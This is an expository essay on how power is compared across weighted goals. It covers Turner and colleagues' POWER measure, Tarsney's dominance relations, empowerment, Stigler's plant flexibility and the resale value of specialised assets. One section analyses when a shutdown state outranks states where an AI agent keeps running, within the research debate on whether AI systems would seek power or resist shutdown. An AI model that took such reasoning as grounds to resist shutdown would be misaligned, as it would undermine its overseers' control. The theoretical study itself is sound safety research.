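# When Changing the Weighting of Goals Reverses Which Position Is More Powerful

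## How power is compared across goals, and when weights can change the answer

Philosophers, economists and researchers who study artificial agents often define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with many different projects. A person under physical restraint has little power because most projects are harder to carry out while restrained. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) start from these two examples and then build a numerical measure of power.

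The account compares positions, meaning the situations an agent can be in, including what it holds and what it can still bring about. Some comparisons are easy. A thousand dollars plus a bus ticket is a more powerful position than the thousand dollars alone, at least if the ticket is no burden to carry. Most comparisons are harder because each position serves some goals better than the other does, so the result depends on how much each goal counts. A goal weighting specifies this by giving every possible goal a share of importance or probability, with the shares summing to 1. Changing the weighting can cause a reversal, in which the other position becomes the more powerful one even though neither position has changed.

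The question arose because several writers on AI risk claim that most goals would give a capable agent reason to seek power, and testing that claim requires a way to rank positions by power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the claim. He distinguishes how useful power is for a goal from what agents with that goal will do. Money would help with many of his own goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank to get it. A ranking of positions can measure only usefulness. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give another reason to measure power. As people hand tasks to AI agents, human control may erode through many small transfers, and tracking that loss requires measuring how much power people still have.

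### The weighted sum

The standard formula adds up how well a position serves each goal, with each goal counted according to its weight:

power of a position = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₘ × sₘ

Here w₁ is the weight on goal 1, and s₁ is the position's score on goal 1, which is the result an agent with that goal would get by making the best use of the position. If a position contains ten options, its score on a goal is the value of the best option for that goal. The other nine add nothing to that score, but they may raise the scores on other goals.

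Economists had this formula before AI researchers did and used it to measure freedom. Foster's *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing* describes a version that Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1995. A person picks a menu now, learns her preferences later, and then takes her favourite item. Arrow measures the freedom a menu offers by averaging the value of its best item across her possible preferences, weighted by their probabilities.

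Foster's example is a film fan who wants dance scenes on some nights and fights on others. A dance film is worth 5 to her on a dance night and −5 on a fight night, a fight film is worth −3 on a dance night and 3 on a fight night, and a bland film is always worth 0. She picks the better film on the menu each night, so {dance film, bland film} scores 5 on dance nights and 0 on fight nights, while {bland film, fight film} scores 0 and 3. If both kinds of night are equally likely, the menu with the dance film has the higher average score, 2.5 to 1.5. If dance nights make up less than three eighths of nights, the menu with the fight film has the higher average.

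An even smaller case shows the mechanism. Position A scores 1 on goal 1 and 0 on goal 2. Position B scores 0.6 on both. Let w be the weight on goal 1, so that goal 2 has weight 1 − w. Then

power of A = w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0 = w

power of B = w × 0.6 + (1 − w) × 0.6 = 0.6

A is more powerful than B only if w, the weight on goal 1, exceeds 0.6. With equal weights B leads by 0.6 to 0.5, and with w = 0.7 A leads by 0.7 to 0.6. The two positions tie at w = 0.6, which is called the threshold weight.

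The threshold can be calculated from the scores. Suppose A beats B by a margin g on goal 1 and loses by a margin l on goal 2. A leads when w × g > (1 − w) × l, or w > l/(g + l). In the example, g is 0.4 and l is 0.6, so the threshold is again 0.6. A position that wins by 0.9 on goal 1 and loses by 0.1 on goal 2 leads whenever the weight on goal 1 is above 0.1. The formula also works with many goals if they are divided into those that favour A and those that favour B, the relative weights within each group are fixed, and g and l are the average margins in the two groups.

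### When no weighting can reverse the order

One position dominates another if it serves every goal at least as well and some goal better. For any two positions whose scores differ somewhere, some change of weighting reverses their order exactly when neither dominates. The proof takes two lines:

- If A dominates B, every term in A's sum is at least as large as the matching term in B's, so B never leads.
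- If neither dominates, A does better on some goal and B does better on another; put all the weight on A's goal and A leads, put it all on B's goal and B leads.

Requiring every goal to get some weight does not rule out any of these reversals. The sums change smoothly with the weights, so if putting 100 percent of the weight on one goal reverses the comparison, a share close enough to 100 percent, perhaps 99.9 percent, also does. Foster states the same result for Arrow's measure, where a comparison of two menus holds for all probabilities exactly when one menu's best item is at least as good as the other's under every preference.

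Dominance depends on which goals are on the list. With a single goal, any two positions are comparable. Foster shows that if the list contains every logically possible preference over the items, one menu does at least as well as another on every goal only if it contains everything on the other menu. Between these extremes, one position can dominate another even when the goals rank the outcomes in opposite orders. The film fan's two moods rank all the films in opposite orders, yet a menu with the two extreme films dominates a menu with two films from the middle, because the menu of extremes includes each mood's favourite.

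Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, develops formal versions of dominance for agents that face chance as well as choice. An agent moves through a tree of decisions and random events until it reaches a final outcome. Each plan it could follow produces a lottery, which gives a probability for each outcome. Tarsney treats a position as the set of lotteries the agent can bring about from there, including mixtures, since the agent may choose between plans at random. A goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent picks the lottery with the highest expected utility.

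Tarsney then defines two relations between positions:

- **Inclusion.** Every lottery available in one position is also available in the other, which offers at least one more.
- **Interiority.** The lotteries available in one position all lie strictly inside the set available in the other, so that the larger set expands the options in every direction.

Suppose there are three outcomes, and in the poorest position the agent can get only a lottery that gives each a probability of 1/3. An example of inclusion is a better position that keeps this lottery and adds an option giving outcome 1 a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. An agent that cares only about outcome 1 goes from 1/3 to 1/2, while an agent that cares only about outcome 2 has no use for the new option and stays at 1/3. An example of interiority is a position in which the agent can raise the probability of whichever outcome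 it likes to 1/2. Every agent then gains unless it values all three outcomes equally.

Tarsney's general argument for interiority works the same way. For any agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes, moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one improves on the best lottery in the smaller set. The improved lottery is still in the larger set, so every such agent strictly prefers the larger position. Tarsney shows a weaker result for inclusion. The extra lotteries leave nobody worse off, and for each one, some utility function ranks it above everything in the smaller set. In terms of weights, inclusion allows a tie if all the weight falls on goals for which the extra options are useless, but it never allows a reversal. Interiority rules out even a tie, unless all the weight goes to agents that are indifferent between all outcomes.

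Free information is a case of inclusion, or very nearly one. An agent that receives it loses no options, because it can still do whatever it would have done in ignorance by acting the same way whatever it learns. But Tarsney acknowledges that both relations are demanding, since most real choices close off some possibilities that the alternative would have left open. He suggests that having more money, energy or compute might count as interiority, though only with quite a bit of idealisation. He also proves that ranking all positions, including those that neither relation can compare, requires further assumptions about goals. When neither position dominates the other, the comparison therefore depends on how the goals are weighted.

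### Why a common scale is already a weighting

The threshold of 0.6 between A and B depends on both goals using a scale from 0 to 1. Doubling the scores on goal 1 gives A scores of 2 and 0, and B scores of 1.2 and 0.6. With equal weights, A now leads by 1 to 0.9, where before it trailed. A also leads, by 0.67 to 0.6, if the original scores are kept and the weight on goal 1 is raised to 2/3.

This holds in general because w × (c × s) equals (w × c) × s. Multiplying a goal's scores by c has the same effect on the comparison as multiplying its weight by c and then dividing all the weights by their new total. Adding a constant to a goal's scores doesn't affect the comparison, since it raises both positions' totals equally. Putting two goals on a common scale therefore means choosing weights, even if unintentionally.

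If agents maximise expected utility, their goals do not determine the scale on which to measure their utilities. Such an agent makes the same choices if all its utilities double, so we cannot infer the right unit from its behaviour. Tarsney can rescale every utility function to fit the range from 0 to 1 without affecting his relations, because they depend only on which option each agent prefers. A sum across goals, however, can change when the utilities are rescaled. Foster similarly notes that people can use Arrow's measure only if they agree on the utilities as well as the probabilities, which he regards as a practical drawback.

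A common remedy is to rescale each goal's scores so that the worst position being compared gets 0 and the best gets 1. If A and B are the only positions, A then scores 1 on the first goal and 0 on the second, B scores the reverse, and equal weights give a tie. Equal weighting therefore favours B on the original scale, A after the doubling, and neither after this rescaling.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead choose scores with a natural unit. They measure a person's power by the probability that the person would attain each possible goal, discounted for delay. They point out that this avoids both arbitrary utility scales and "utility monsters", whose unbounded utilities would outweigh everyone else's, because probabilities run from 0 to 1. But certain and immediate attainment scores 1 whether the goal is a cup of tea or a cure for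 a disease, and their neutrality axiom allows goals to be distinguished only by how attainable they are. Someone who thinks the cure should count for more is proposing a different weighting, and using a natural unit is not a reason to reject it.

Their measure also differs from the plain sum because it raises each probability to a power ζ greater than 1 before adding. It then takes a logarithm, which leaves the order of positions unchanged. The exponent reflects a preference for reliability, by which a choice between two certain outcomes should count as more power than a choice between two coin tosses. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a small ζ favours many moderate capabilities, while a large ζ favours peak capability. With ζ = 1, position B leads position A by 1.2 to 1. With ζ = 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham recommend, A leads by 1 to 0.72. The order switches at a ζ of about 1.36,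 with both goals counted equally throughout.

Dominance survives all of this. Stretching a goal's scale, or bending it with an exponent, never changes which position does better on that goal.

### Probability distributions over goals

A list of two goals is a simplified example. In the formal literature, a goal is usually a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world, with higher numbers for states that better satisfy the goal. There are infinitely many reward functions, so a probability distribution over them replaces the list of weights, and an average replaces the sum. Regions of the distribution with more probability affect the average more, just as goals with larger weights affect the sum more.

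The most common choice is independent uniform goals, in which each outcome's value comes from a separate, even draw between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues note that this is the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that builds in the least information beyond the range itself. It also makes power easy to compute. If an agent can pick any one of n outcomes, it picks the one with the highest value, so its power is the expected best of n draws. The chance that all n draws fall below a number x is xⁿ. The expected maximum is the area under 1 − xⁿ between 0 and 1, which is

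1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

One outcome gives 1/2, two give 2/3, three give 3/4 and ten give 10/11. The second outcome adds about 0.17, but the eleventh adds less than 0.01.

This distribution is convenient, but it is one weighting among many, and it gives almost no weight to some kinds of goal. A single-state goal, for instance, gives value 1 to one state and 0 to all others. With ten states, independent uniform draws have a one-in-a-billion chance of coming close to such a goal, if "close" means one value above 0.9 and the other nine below 0.1.

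The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, accounts for delay by multiplying a reward's value once for every step of waiting. A reward ten steps away keeps about 90 percent of its value with γ = 0.99 and about 35 percent with γ = 0.9, so an agent with γ near 1 is patient. The discount rate is separate from the goal weighting, but it changes the positions' scores and therefore the threshold weight at which their ranking reverses. Suppose position A reaches goal 1 only after two steps, while B's scores stay at 0.6. With γ = 0.9, A's score on goal 1 drops to 0.81 and the threshold weight rises from 0.6 to about 0.74. Once γ falls below about 0.77, A's score on goal 1 falls below 0.6 and B scores higher under every weighting. A test of whether changing the weights causes a reversal therefore has to hold γ fixed.

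Turner and colleagues combine these pieces in a measure they call POWER. For a state s it is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions R of [V(R, s, γ) − R(s)]

where V is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent with reward function R can collect starting from s. They subtract R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent has no control over being there. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1, and it means that an agent sure of reward 1 at every future step scores exactly 1.

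In one of their examples, the agent can stay in its current state or move to a neighbouring state, from which it must move straight back. Under independent uniform goals, the current state has a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls as the agent becomes more patient. For a very impatient agent it is close to 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws, because only the next step matters. For a very patient agent it is close to 7/12, or about 0.58, because an agent that prefers the neighbouring state can spend only every other step there.

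POWER comparisons can reverse, and Turner and colleagues say that POWER is sensitive to the choice of distribution. If all the weight is on the single-state goal for a state where the agent can stay, that state has the highest possible POWER, even if the agent can never leave it.

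## A shutdown state against a state with choices left

Turner and colleagues illustrate their measure with a world of eight states. The agent begins at a start state with three exits. One exit leads straight to a shutdown state, where every action keeps the agent in place forever. The other two lead through passages to a left side and a right side. Once on either side, the agent cannot return to the start or reach shutdown.

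In both the left and right states, the agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring state. On the left, which is the earlier example, it has to step straight back from the neighbour, while on the right it can remain there for as long as it likes. The right state therefore gives the agent two places to stay, the left state gives it one place to stay and one to visit, and shutdown gives it only one place to stay.

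### POWER under independent uniform goals

Under independent uniform goals, the three states have the following POWER.

If the shutdown state has value x, the agent receives x at every future step and scores x. When x is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent's average score is 1/2.

On the right, the agent goes to whichever of its two places has the higher value and stays there. Its score is the larger of two draws, which averages 2/3.

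**Left.** Let x be the value of the left state and y the value of its neighbour. If x is larger, the agent stays and scores x. If y is larger, it alternates, collecting y, then x, then y, and so on, for a score of (y + γx)/(1 + γ). In both cases the score equals (max(x, y) + γx)/(1 + γ). Its average, as given earlier, is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 with γ = 0.9.

For every γ strictly between 0 and 1, the right state has the most power, the left state has less, and shutdown has the least. Most people would expect this order, since a system that can still act seems more powerful than one that has stopped for good.

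### A threshold weight of one seventh

Turner and colleagues give an example of this reversal. Under a goal that values only the shutdown state, that state has a POWER of 1, while the left and right states have a POWER of 0 because neither can reach it. They still consider shutdown to have less POWER than the right state, in the sense that the right state scores at least as high under most permuted weightings, which swap the values that states receive.

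Putting all the weight on one goal is extreme, but the reversal needs much less than that. Let ε be the weight on the shutdown goal and spread the remaining 1 − ε over independent uniform goals. Then

POWER of shutdown = ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × 1/2

POWER of the right state = ε × 0 + (1 − ε) × 2/3

The two are equal when 3 + 3ε = 4 − 4ε, so the threshold weight is 1/7, or about 14 percent. The left state falls behind shutdown at a smaller weight because its lead under independent uniform goals is only (1/6)/(1 + γ). Its threshold is 1/(7 + 6γ), which is about 1/13 for a very patient agent. The table gives the scores for such an agent.

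| Weight on the shutdown goal | Shutdown | Left state | Right state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.667 |
| 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.554 | 0.633 |
| 0.10 | 0.550 | 0.525 | 0.600 |
| 0.20 | 0.600 | 0.467 | 0.533 |

The threshold is low because shutdown leads by 1 on its own goal, whereas the right state leads by an average of only 1/6 on the others.

Giving the running agent more choices raises the threshold, but never above 1/3. If the agent can stay in any of n places, all one step away, it scores n/(n + 1) on average under independent uniform goals, and the threshold becomes (n − 1)/(3n + 1). That is 0.20 for three places, 0.29 for ten and 0.33 for a hundred. The agent cannot score above 1, so its lead over shutdown's average of 1/2 stays below 1/2. A lead of 1/2 against an opposing lead of 1 would give a threshold of 1/3.

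The ceiling of 1/3 depends largely on the assumption that the other goals value shutdown at 1/2 on average, the same as any other state. But most goals might plausibly get almost nothing from a world in which the agent has stopped. If all the other goals give shutdown a value of 0, the threshold for the right state with its two places rises from 1/7 to 2/5, and the ceiling for many places rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Putting more than half the weight on the shutdown goal therefore always puts shutdown ahead, as long as the running agent cannot reach shutdown.

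Giving more weight to single-state goals in general does not by itself favour shutdown. If every goal is a single-state goal and all eight states get equal weight, shutdown scores 1/8 and the right state scores 2/8, one share for each state where the agent can stay. Shutdown scores higher only if its own goal carries more weight than the goals for the right state and its neighbour combined.

As the weight on the shutdown goal rises, the ranking by average value can also reverse before most goals favour shutdown. Suppose a patient agent must choose between shutdown and the right side. Under independent uniform goals, shutdown has the highest value of the three resting places one time in three. With weight ε on the shutdown goal, the share of goals that favour shutdown is ε + (1 − ε)/3, which exceeds one half only when ε is above 1/4. For weights between 1/7 and 1/4, shutdown has more POWER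 even though most of the weight lies on goals that the right side serves better, because the two options differ in value as much as possible under the shutdown goal but only a little under a typical uniform goal.

### Whether the running agent can still reach shutdown

All these thresholds depend on the agent being unable to reach shutdown from the right state. From the start state, it can enter shutdown at the next step, and it loses nothing by starting one step away because POWER leaves out the reward for the current state. On the shutdown goal, the start state and the shutdown state both score 1. On any other goal, the start state scores at least as much, because the agent can always enter shutdown and often has a better option. No weighting of goals can therefore give the shutdown state more POWER than the start state.

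In states between these cases, the agent can reach shutdown after a delay. Suppose the right state had an exit that let the agent reach shutdown d steps later than it would from the start state. It would then score γᵈ on the shutdown goal instead of 0, and its score on the other goals would still be at least 2/3. With γ = 0.99, the threshold weight is at least 94 percent for a delay of one step, 64 percent for ten steps and 21 percent for a hundred. As the delay grows further, the guaranteed threshold falls back towards 1/7. An off switch that might fail has a similar effect, because the agent's score on the shutdown goal is then only the probability that the switch works.

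Tarsney gives a more general reason to rank survival above death. A destroyed agent can only do nothing, so it faces a single lottery over outcomes. With some idealisation, a surviving agent could produce the same lottery by doing nothing, and it could also produce others by acting. Tarsney therefore calls survival superior by inclusion. He adds that it is typically superior by interiority as well, except when the lottery after death lies on the boundary of what the survivor can achieve. For example, if the agent's death would make some outcome certain, survival and death tie for an agent that wants precisely that outcome.

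This argument and the graph seem to conflict because they describe shutdown differently. In the graph, shutdown is a state of its own, and a goal can give it value directly. An agent that idles on the right side is not in that state, however little it does. For Tarsney's idealisation to hold, idling has to lead to the same outcomes as being destroyed, so whether the agent is still running cannot be part of the outcomes. A goal of the form "this system is off" breaks the equivalence. So would an ordinary goal if other people react to the agent's survival. Suppose the operators will replace a system once it is off, and the replacement will complete a project with probability 0.9. While the old system runs, the project succeeds with probability 0.6 if the system idles and 0.7 if it does its best. If the old system cares only about the project, shutdown serves its goal better, even though it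 does not value being off in itself.

The case for dominance is therefore good when a running system can switch itself off promptly and reliably, or when people would respond to an idle system just as they would to one that had been shut down. It fails when continuing to run rules out something that only shutdown provides.

### Satisfaction and control

It is odd to call an agent powerful when it has no choices. A prisoner who wants only to be in her cell has what she wants, but the cell gives her no power to get it. On this view, the shutdown state scores 1 because the world happens to match the goal, and calling the result a reversal of power confuses satisfaction with power.

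Theorists of voting have long distinguished being on the winning side from having influenced the result. *Voting in the European Union*, a study of a proposed system of vote weights, uses the example of a "dummy", a voter whose vote never makes a difference. Even a dummy is on the winning side with probability one half, so a measure of influence can count only the excess over one half. The shutdown state's 1/2 under independent uniform goals resembles the dummy's, because it is the average value of an outcome that the agent did nothing to select.

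The same correction can be made to POWER by subtracting, for each goal, what the agent would get by choosing at random. In the shutdown state, the best choice and a random choice give the same result, so the excess is 0 for every goal, including the shutdown goal. In the right state, an agent that picks one of the two places at random and stays there averages 1/2, so the excess is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 under independent uniform goals and 0 on the shutdown goal. The right state's excess is now at least as large on every goal and larger on some, so the right state dominates and the threshold of 1/7 disappears.

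Turner and colleagues propose an extension of POWER that points to the same conclusion. They observe that some policy has a person buy the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that the person has the power to win. For agents of limited ability, they therefore replace the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. Suppose an agent in the right state picks the better of its two places with probability q. Its average score is (1 + q)/3, which falls from 2/3 for a perfect chooser to 1/2 for one that guesses. At q = 0.75, the threshold weight on the shutdown goal is 1/13, and for a guesser any positive weight puts shutdown ahead. The shutdown state's score is the same at every level of skill, so it is hard to describe as a measure of ability.

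However, the correction raises a position's measured power when its worse option gets worse, even though this helps nobody. Suppose that, under some goal, one position offers options worth 1 and 0.9, and another offers options worth 1 and 0. The agent can get 1 in both, but the excess over a random choice is 0.05 in the first position and 0.5 in the second. The correction also doesn't remove reversals between positions that both contain choices. The left state has a positive excess and the right state has none under a goal that values only the left state's neighbour, and the reverse is true under a goal that values only the right state's neighbour.

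Which version to use depends on the purpose. The objection is convincing if the question is how much an agent controls. If the question is which position serves agents with various goals, the score should include satisfaction, because an agent at the start state with the shutdown goal will head for shutdown whether or not that counts as power. Arguments about whether AI systems would resist being turned off concern the second question, so the weight on goals that favour shutdown still matters for them.

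### Counting reachable states

Another way to avoid the reversal is to leave goals out of the measure. The best-known attempt is empowerment, which *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) presents as a formal account of being prepared. The paper opens with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even if they had no bottle to open and had not compared the lives they might lead with the corkscrew and without it.

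Empowerment measures how much an agent could influence what it later observes. Formally, it is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions A to its later sensor readings S:

empowerment = maximum over ways of choosing A of I(S; A)

Here I(S; A) is the mutual information, the average number of bits someone learns about the actions by seeing the readings. One bit corresponds to a yes-or-no choice that can be identified from the readings. If each action has one definite result, the formula reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach within the chosen number of steps.

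In the shutdown state that number is one, so empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) states that all actions in any terminal state lead to the same state, which is sufficient for zero empowerment. Salge and colleagues treat vanishing empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death. Zero is the lowest possible value and the definition contains no goals, so no goal weighting can rank shutdown above a state with choices.

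The graph also shows a difference that empowerment does not capture. The left and right states each have one bit of empowerment at every horizon, because after any number of steps the agent could be in either of two places. On the right it can stay in either place, while on the left it can stay in only one, but this does not change the number of places it could be in. At the left state's neighbour, the agent can only step back, so one-step empowerment is zero, as low as in shutdown, although two-step empowerment is one bit.

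Turner and colleagues object to this dependence on an arbitrary horizon, which takes the place of the discount rate. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment alternates between even and odd numbers of steps, so it has no limit as the horizon grows. Another example compares two worlds in which the agent passes through an intermediate state on its way to a later one. Only one of them lets the agent choose the best intermediate state and the best later state independently. Empowerment is the same in both worlds at every horizon, because it depends only on where the agent can be at a given moment and not on the paths it can take. They acknowledge that a version based on whole trajectories might fix these problems.

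A more basic difficulty is that counting treats all options as equally important. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, derived counting from three axioms that each look plausible, and called the resulting principle naive. Under one of these axioms, all situations without choice are equally free, so being stuck in shutdown is no better or worse than being stuck anywhere else in the graph. The shutdown goal contradicts this judgement, so the axiom rules out the reversal by assumption.

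Counting and POWER agree when the goals treat the outcomes alike. If the agent can go to any of n places and stay there, empowerment is log₂ n, which rises with n, as POWER does under independent uniform goals. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), conjectures a looser connection, that a function of empowerment is a lower bound on POWER in deterministic worlds with an absorbing state. The idea is that an agent can at least pick the best of the states it can reach at a given step.

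*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves a related bound for worlds with a finite number of states. An agent with a set of learned skills finds out the reward function, then uses the skill that gets the most reward. If the rewards come from a distribution that treats every state alike, the average reward is at least proportional to the information that the skills carry about future states. But the more empowered of two positions does not always get more reward. In one example, an agent can reliably reach either of two places from the first position, while from the second it can aim at any of three but sometimes lands in the wrong one. The first position has more empowerment, but the second gets more reward on average. If the distribution favours some states over others, the lower bound no longer holds, and the paper proves that a position can have arbitrarily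 high empowerment while the skills gain almost nothing.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a numerical example of such a failure. A person has three steps in which to pursue one of four goals, and a robot decides which of two sets of controls will work. The first set is a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes eight choices per step, 512 possible histories and an empowerment of 9 bits. The second set lets the person reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which makes 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. Empowerment is more than 5 bits higher with the switches, even though they let the person attain none of the goals, while the other controls let her attain whichever one she has. The repair that Turner and colleagues suggest does not help, because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues already count whole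 trajectories. Someone who cared about the four goals would reverse the ranking, though someone who cared about the patterns on the board would agree with it.

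## Special-purpose against general-purpose resources

A bread machine makes bread with less effort than an oven does, but an oven can also roast a chicken. Which one gives its owner more power depends on how much of what she may want to cook is bread. The same comparison arises whenever a resource can be suited to either one task or many.

Suppose a specialised machine scores 1 on its own task and 0 on every other, while a general machine at the same price scores g on every task, where g is between 0 and 1. This is the earlier comparison of positions A and B, with g in place of 0.6. If the specialised machine's task has weight w, the specialised machine has a power of w and the general machine has a power of g, so the threshold weight is g. If g is 0.5, for example, the general machine is less powerful only when the specialised machine's task carries more than half the weight.

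Equal weights strongly favor general-purpose machines. If there are twenty tasks with a weight of 0.05 each, a general-purpose machine beats any single-task tool as long as it does each task more than a twentieth as well as the best tool for it. Few people would buy a machine that barely meets this standard, because few are that unsure of what they will be doing. A bakery, for example, can put nearly all the weight on bread.

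### Selling the machine

The score of 0 on other tasks assumes that the owner is stuck with the machine. Usually she can sell it. Suppose a sale recovers a fraction ρ of the price, and she spends the proceeds on a share of a general machine, or on renting one for part of the time. She then scores ρ × g on the other tasks, and

power of the specialised machine with resale = w + (1 − w) × ρg

This equals g when

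w = g(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρg)

With g = 0.5, the threshold is 0.50 without resale, 0.39 if the owner recovers 35 percent of the price, and 0.20 if she recovers 75 percent. If she recovers the full price, the threshold is 0 and the specialised machine dominates, because she can exchange it for a general one at no loss whenever her goals require it.

The owner of the general machine can sell too. If she recovers a fraction r of its price, she can buy a share r of the specialised machine, which helps only when r is larger than g. With g = 0.5, ρ = 0.35 and r = 0.6, she scores 0.6 on the specialised task, and the threshold rises from 0.39 to 0.45. If both machines resell at full price, both owners score 1 on the specialised task and g on everything else, so the machines tie under every weighting.

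Resale therefore limits reversals. Without it, moving all the weight from other tasks to the specialised one raises the specialised machine's power from 0 to 1. With g = 0.5, the same shift raises it from 0.175 to 1 when ρ = 0.35, and only from 0.5 to 1 with full resale. Some kinds of specialisation have no resale market, as when a person or an AI system trains for a single task.

### Stigler's two plants

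The economist George Stigler described a version of this choice in 1939, with levels of output as the goals. A factory that is certain to make X units a week can use a plant designed for exactly that output, and its costs at X will be lower than those of a plant that has to run tolerably well at anything from half of X to twice X. Weiss (2001), in *Flexibility and Competition in U.S. Food Manufacturing Industries*, quotes the passage and follows Stigler in measuring flexibility by the slope of the marginal cost curve. Marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, climbs steeply as output grows in an inflexible plant and stays nearly flat in a flexible one.

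Some invented numbers show how the choice works. Let q be the number of units made in a week.

weekly cost of the specialised plant = 100q + (q − 100)²

weekly cost of the flexible plant = 100q + 1,200 + ¼(q − 100)²

Each extra unit raises marginal cost by $2 in the specialised plant and by 50 cents in the flexible one. The flatter curve costs the flexible plant an additional $1,200 a week.

| Weekly output | Cost per unit, specialised plant | Cost per unit, flexible plant |
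|---|---|---|
| 50 | $150.00 | $136.50 |
| 100 | $100.00 | $112.00 |
| 200 | $150.00 | $118.50 |

The specialised plant is cheaper as long as output stays within 40 units of 100. Over many weeks, the flexible plant has the lower average cost if ¾ of the average squared distance from 100 exceeds 1,200, or equivalently if the average squared distance exceeds 1,600. If output averages 100, this means a standard deviation of more than 40 units.

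Suppose the factory makes 100 units in some weeks, and in the rest makes 50 or 150 equally often. The specialised plant is cheaper if more than 36 percent of weeks are 100-unit weeks, so 0.36 is the threshold weight on the output it was designed for. Average output is 100 whatever that share is, so the owner cannot choose between the plants from a forecast of average demand alone and also needs to know how much demand varies from week to week.

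The distance from 100 is squared, so large departures count heavily even when they are rare. If the factory makes 100 units in most weeks and 200 in the rest, the flexible plant is cheaper once more than 16 percent of weeks are 200-unit weeks.

Weiss studies a related choice in a model where firms know the demand they face. The flexible plant has a fixed cost, and the inflexible one has none. Over some range of that cost, a monopolist picks the inflexible plant even though the flexible one would bring a larger total gain to the firm and its customers. The ranking of the same two plants reverses because the firm gives no weight to its customers' gains.

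The cost of flexibility varies. *Displaced Capital* (Ramey and Shapiro 2001) describes a visit to one car assembly plant, where the company paid an extra 10 or 15 percent for machine tools that it could easily reconfigure. A given budget therefore bought about 87 to 91 percent as much reconfigurable capacity as fixed capacity, which suggests a g of roughly 0.9. Ignoring resale, fixed tools are then the better choice only if the company is at least about 90 percent sure which job they will do. This g applies only to jobs that the tools can be reconfigured for, since they are no more useful than fixed tools for anything else.

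### What specialised equipment fetches

The best evidence on ρ comes from bankruptcies. A US company in Chapter 11 bankruptcy continues to operate, but it must report how much it would get for its assets if it closed and sold them over six months to a year. The estimates commonly come from professional appraisers who inspect the assets on site. Kermani and Ma (2022), in *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, collected these reports for about 400 cases filed between 2000 and 2018 in nearly 50 industries. They divided each estimated sale value by the asset's net book value (its cost minus depreciation).

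The average industry recovers 35 percent on its fixed assets, meaning property, plant and equipment. Lyondell Chemical, for example, expected to recover $1.6 billion, or 17 percent, on its $9.4 billion of fixed assets, but 75 percent on its inventory and the full amount on its cash.

The table shows the threshold weight calculated from the formula for some of the industry averages. These thresholds are illustrations, since nobody has measured g for these industries.

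| Fixed assets in | Share recovered (ρ) | Threshold if g = 0.5 | Threshold if g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Chemical products | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Average industry | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Air transport | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Transportation services | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.60 |

At the average rate, resale lowers the threshold by about a fifth when g is 0.5 and by about a tenth when g is 0.8. In most industries, a buyer of specialised equipment still needs to be nearly as sure of using it as someone who could never sell it.

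A company in Chapter 11 may have a motive to understate what a sale would bring, because a low figure makes reorganising look better than closing. Kermani and Ma reply that the median company in their sample is worth about twice as much in operation as in pieces, so it has little need to understate the sale figure. Their comparison with actual sales is more persuasive. Auctions of construction equipment recovered 55 percent, compared with the roughly 60 percent that their data imply. For aerospace machinery, their average of 32 percent is close to the 28 percent that Ramey and Shapiro found earlier.

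Ramey and Shapiro used records from three large aerospace plants in southern California that wound down in the 1990s. The plants closed because defence spending had fallen after the Cold War, not because their equipment was bad, and they sold all of it, including the pieces that were hard to sell. For 129 lots from one plant, the records gave both the original price and the sale price. After allowing for age, the equipment sold for an average of 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost. Machine tools, which usually have a good second-hand market, brought less than 40 cents, and more specialised types of equipment brought even less. Ramey and Shapiro also cite a newspaper report of a gantry profiler, a machine that moves large pieces of wing or fuselage to the cutting tools, which cost $5 million new and sold at auction for $2,500.

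Their explanation is that equipment is a bundle of features, and a buyer in another industry pays only for the ones she can use. One company outside aerospace bought a wind tunnel that could produce winds up to 270 miles per hour. It rented the tunnel for $900 an hour to architects and bicycle helmet designers, most of whom needed only low speeds. The economics department of the University of California at Riverside occupied a converted motel where every office had its own shower.

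Kermani and Ma find a similar pattern across industries, with lower recovery where assets are harder to transport, more customised or quicker to wear out. These three features account for nearly 40 percent of the differences in recovery between industries. Their estimates imply a recovery rate of about 100 percent for an asset with no transport cost, customisation or depreciation.

They also test whether resale value affects companies' investment. When uncertainty rises, companies cut investment in fixed assets, and they cut it more in industries where those assets resell badly. The estimated effect of uncertainty disappears at a recovery rate of 100 percent. This fits the formula, since a buyer who can get all her money back does not need to know which goals she will have later.

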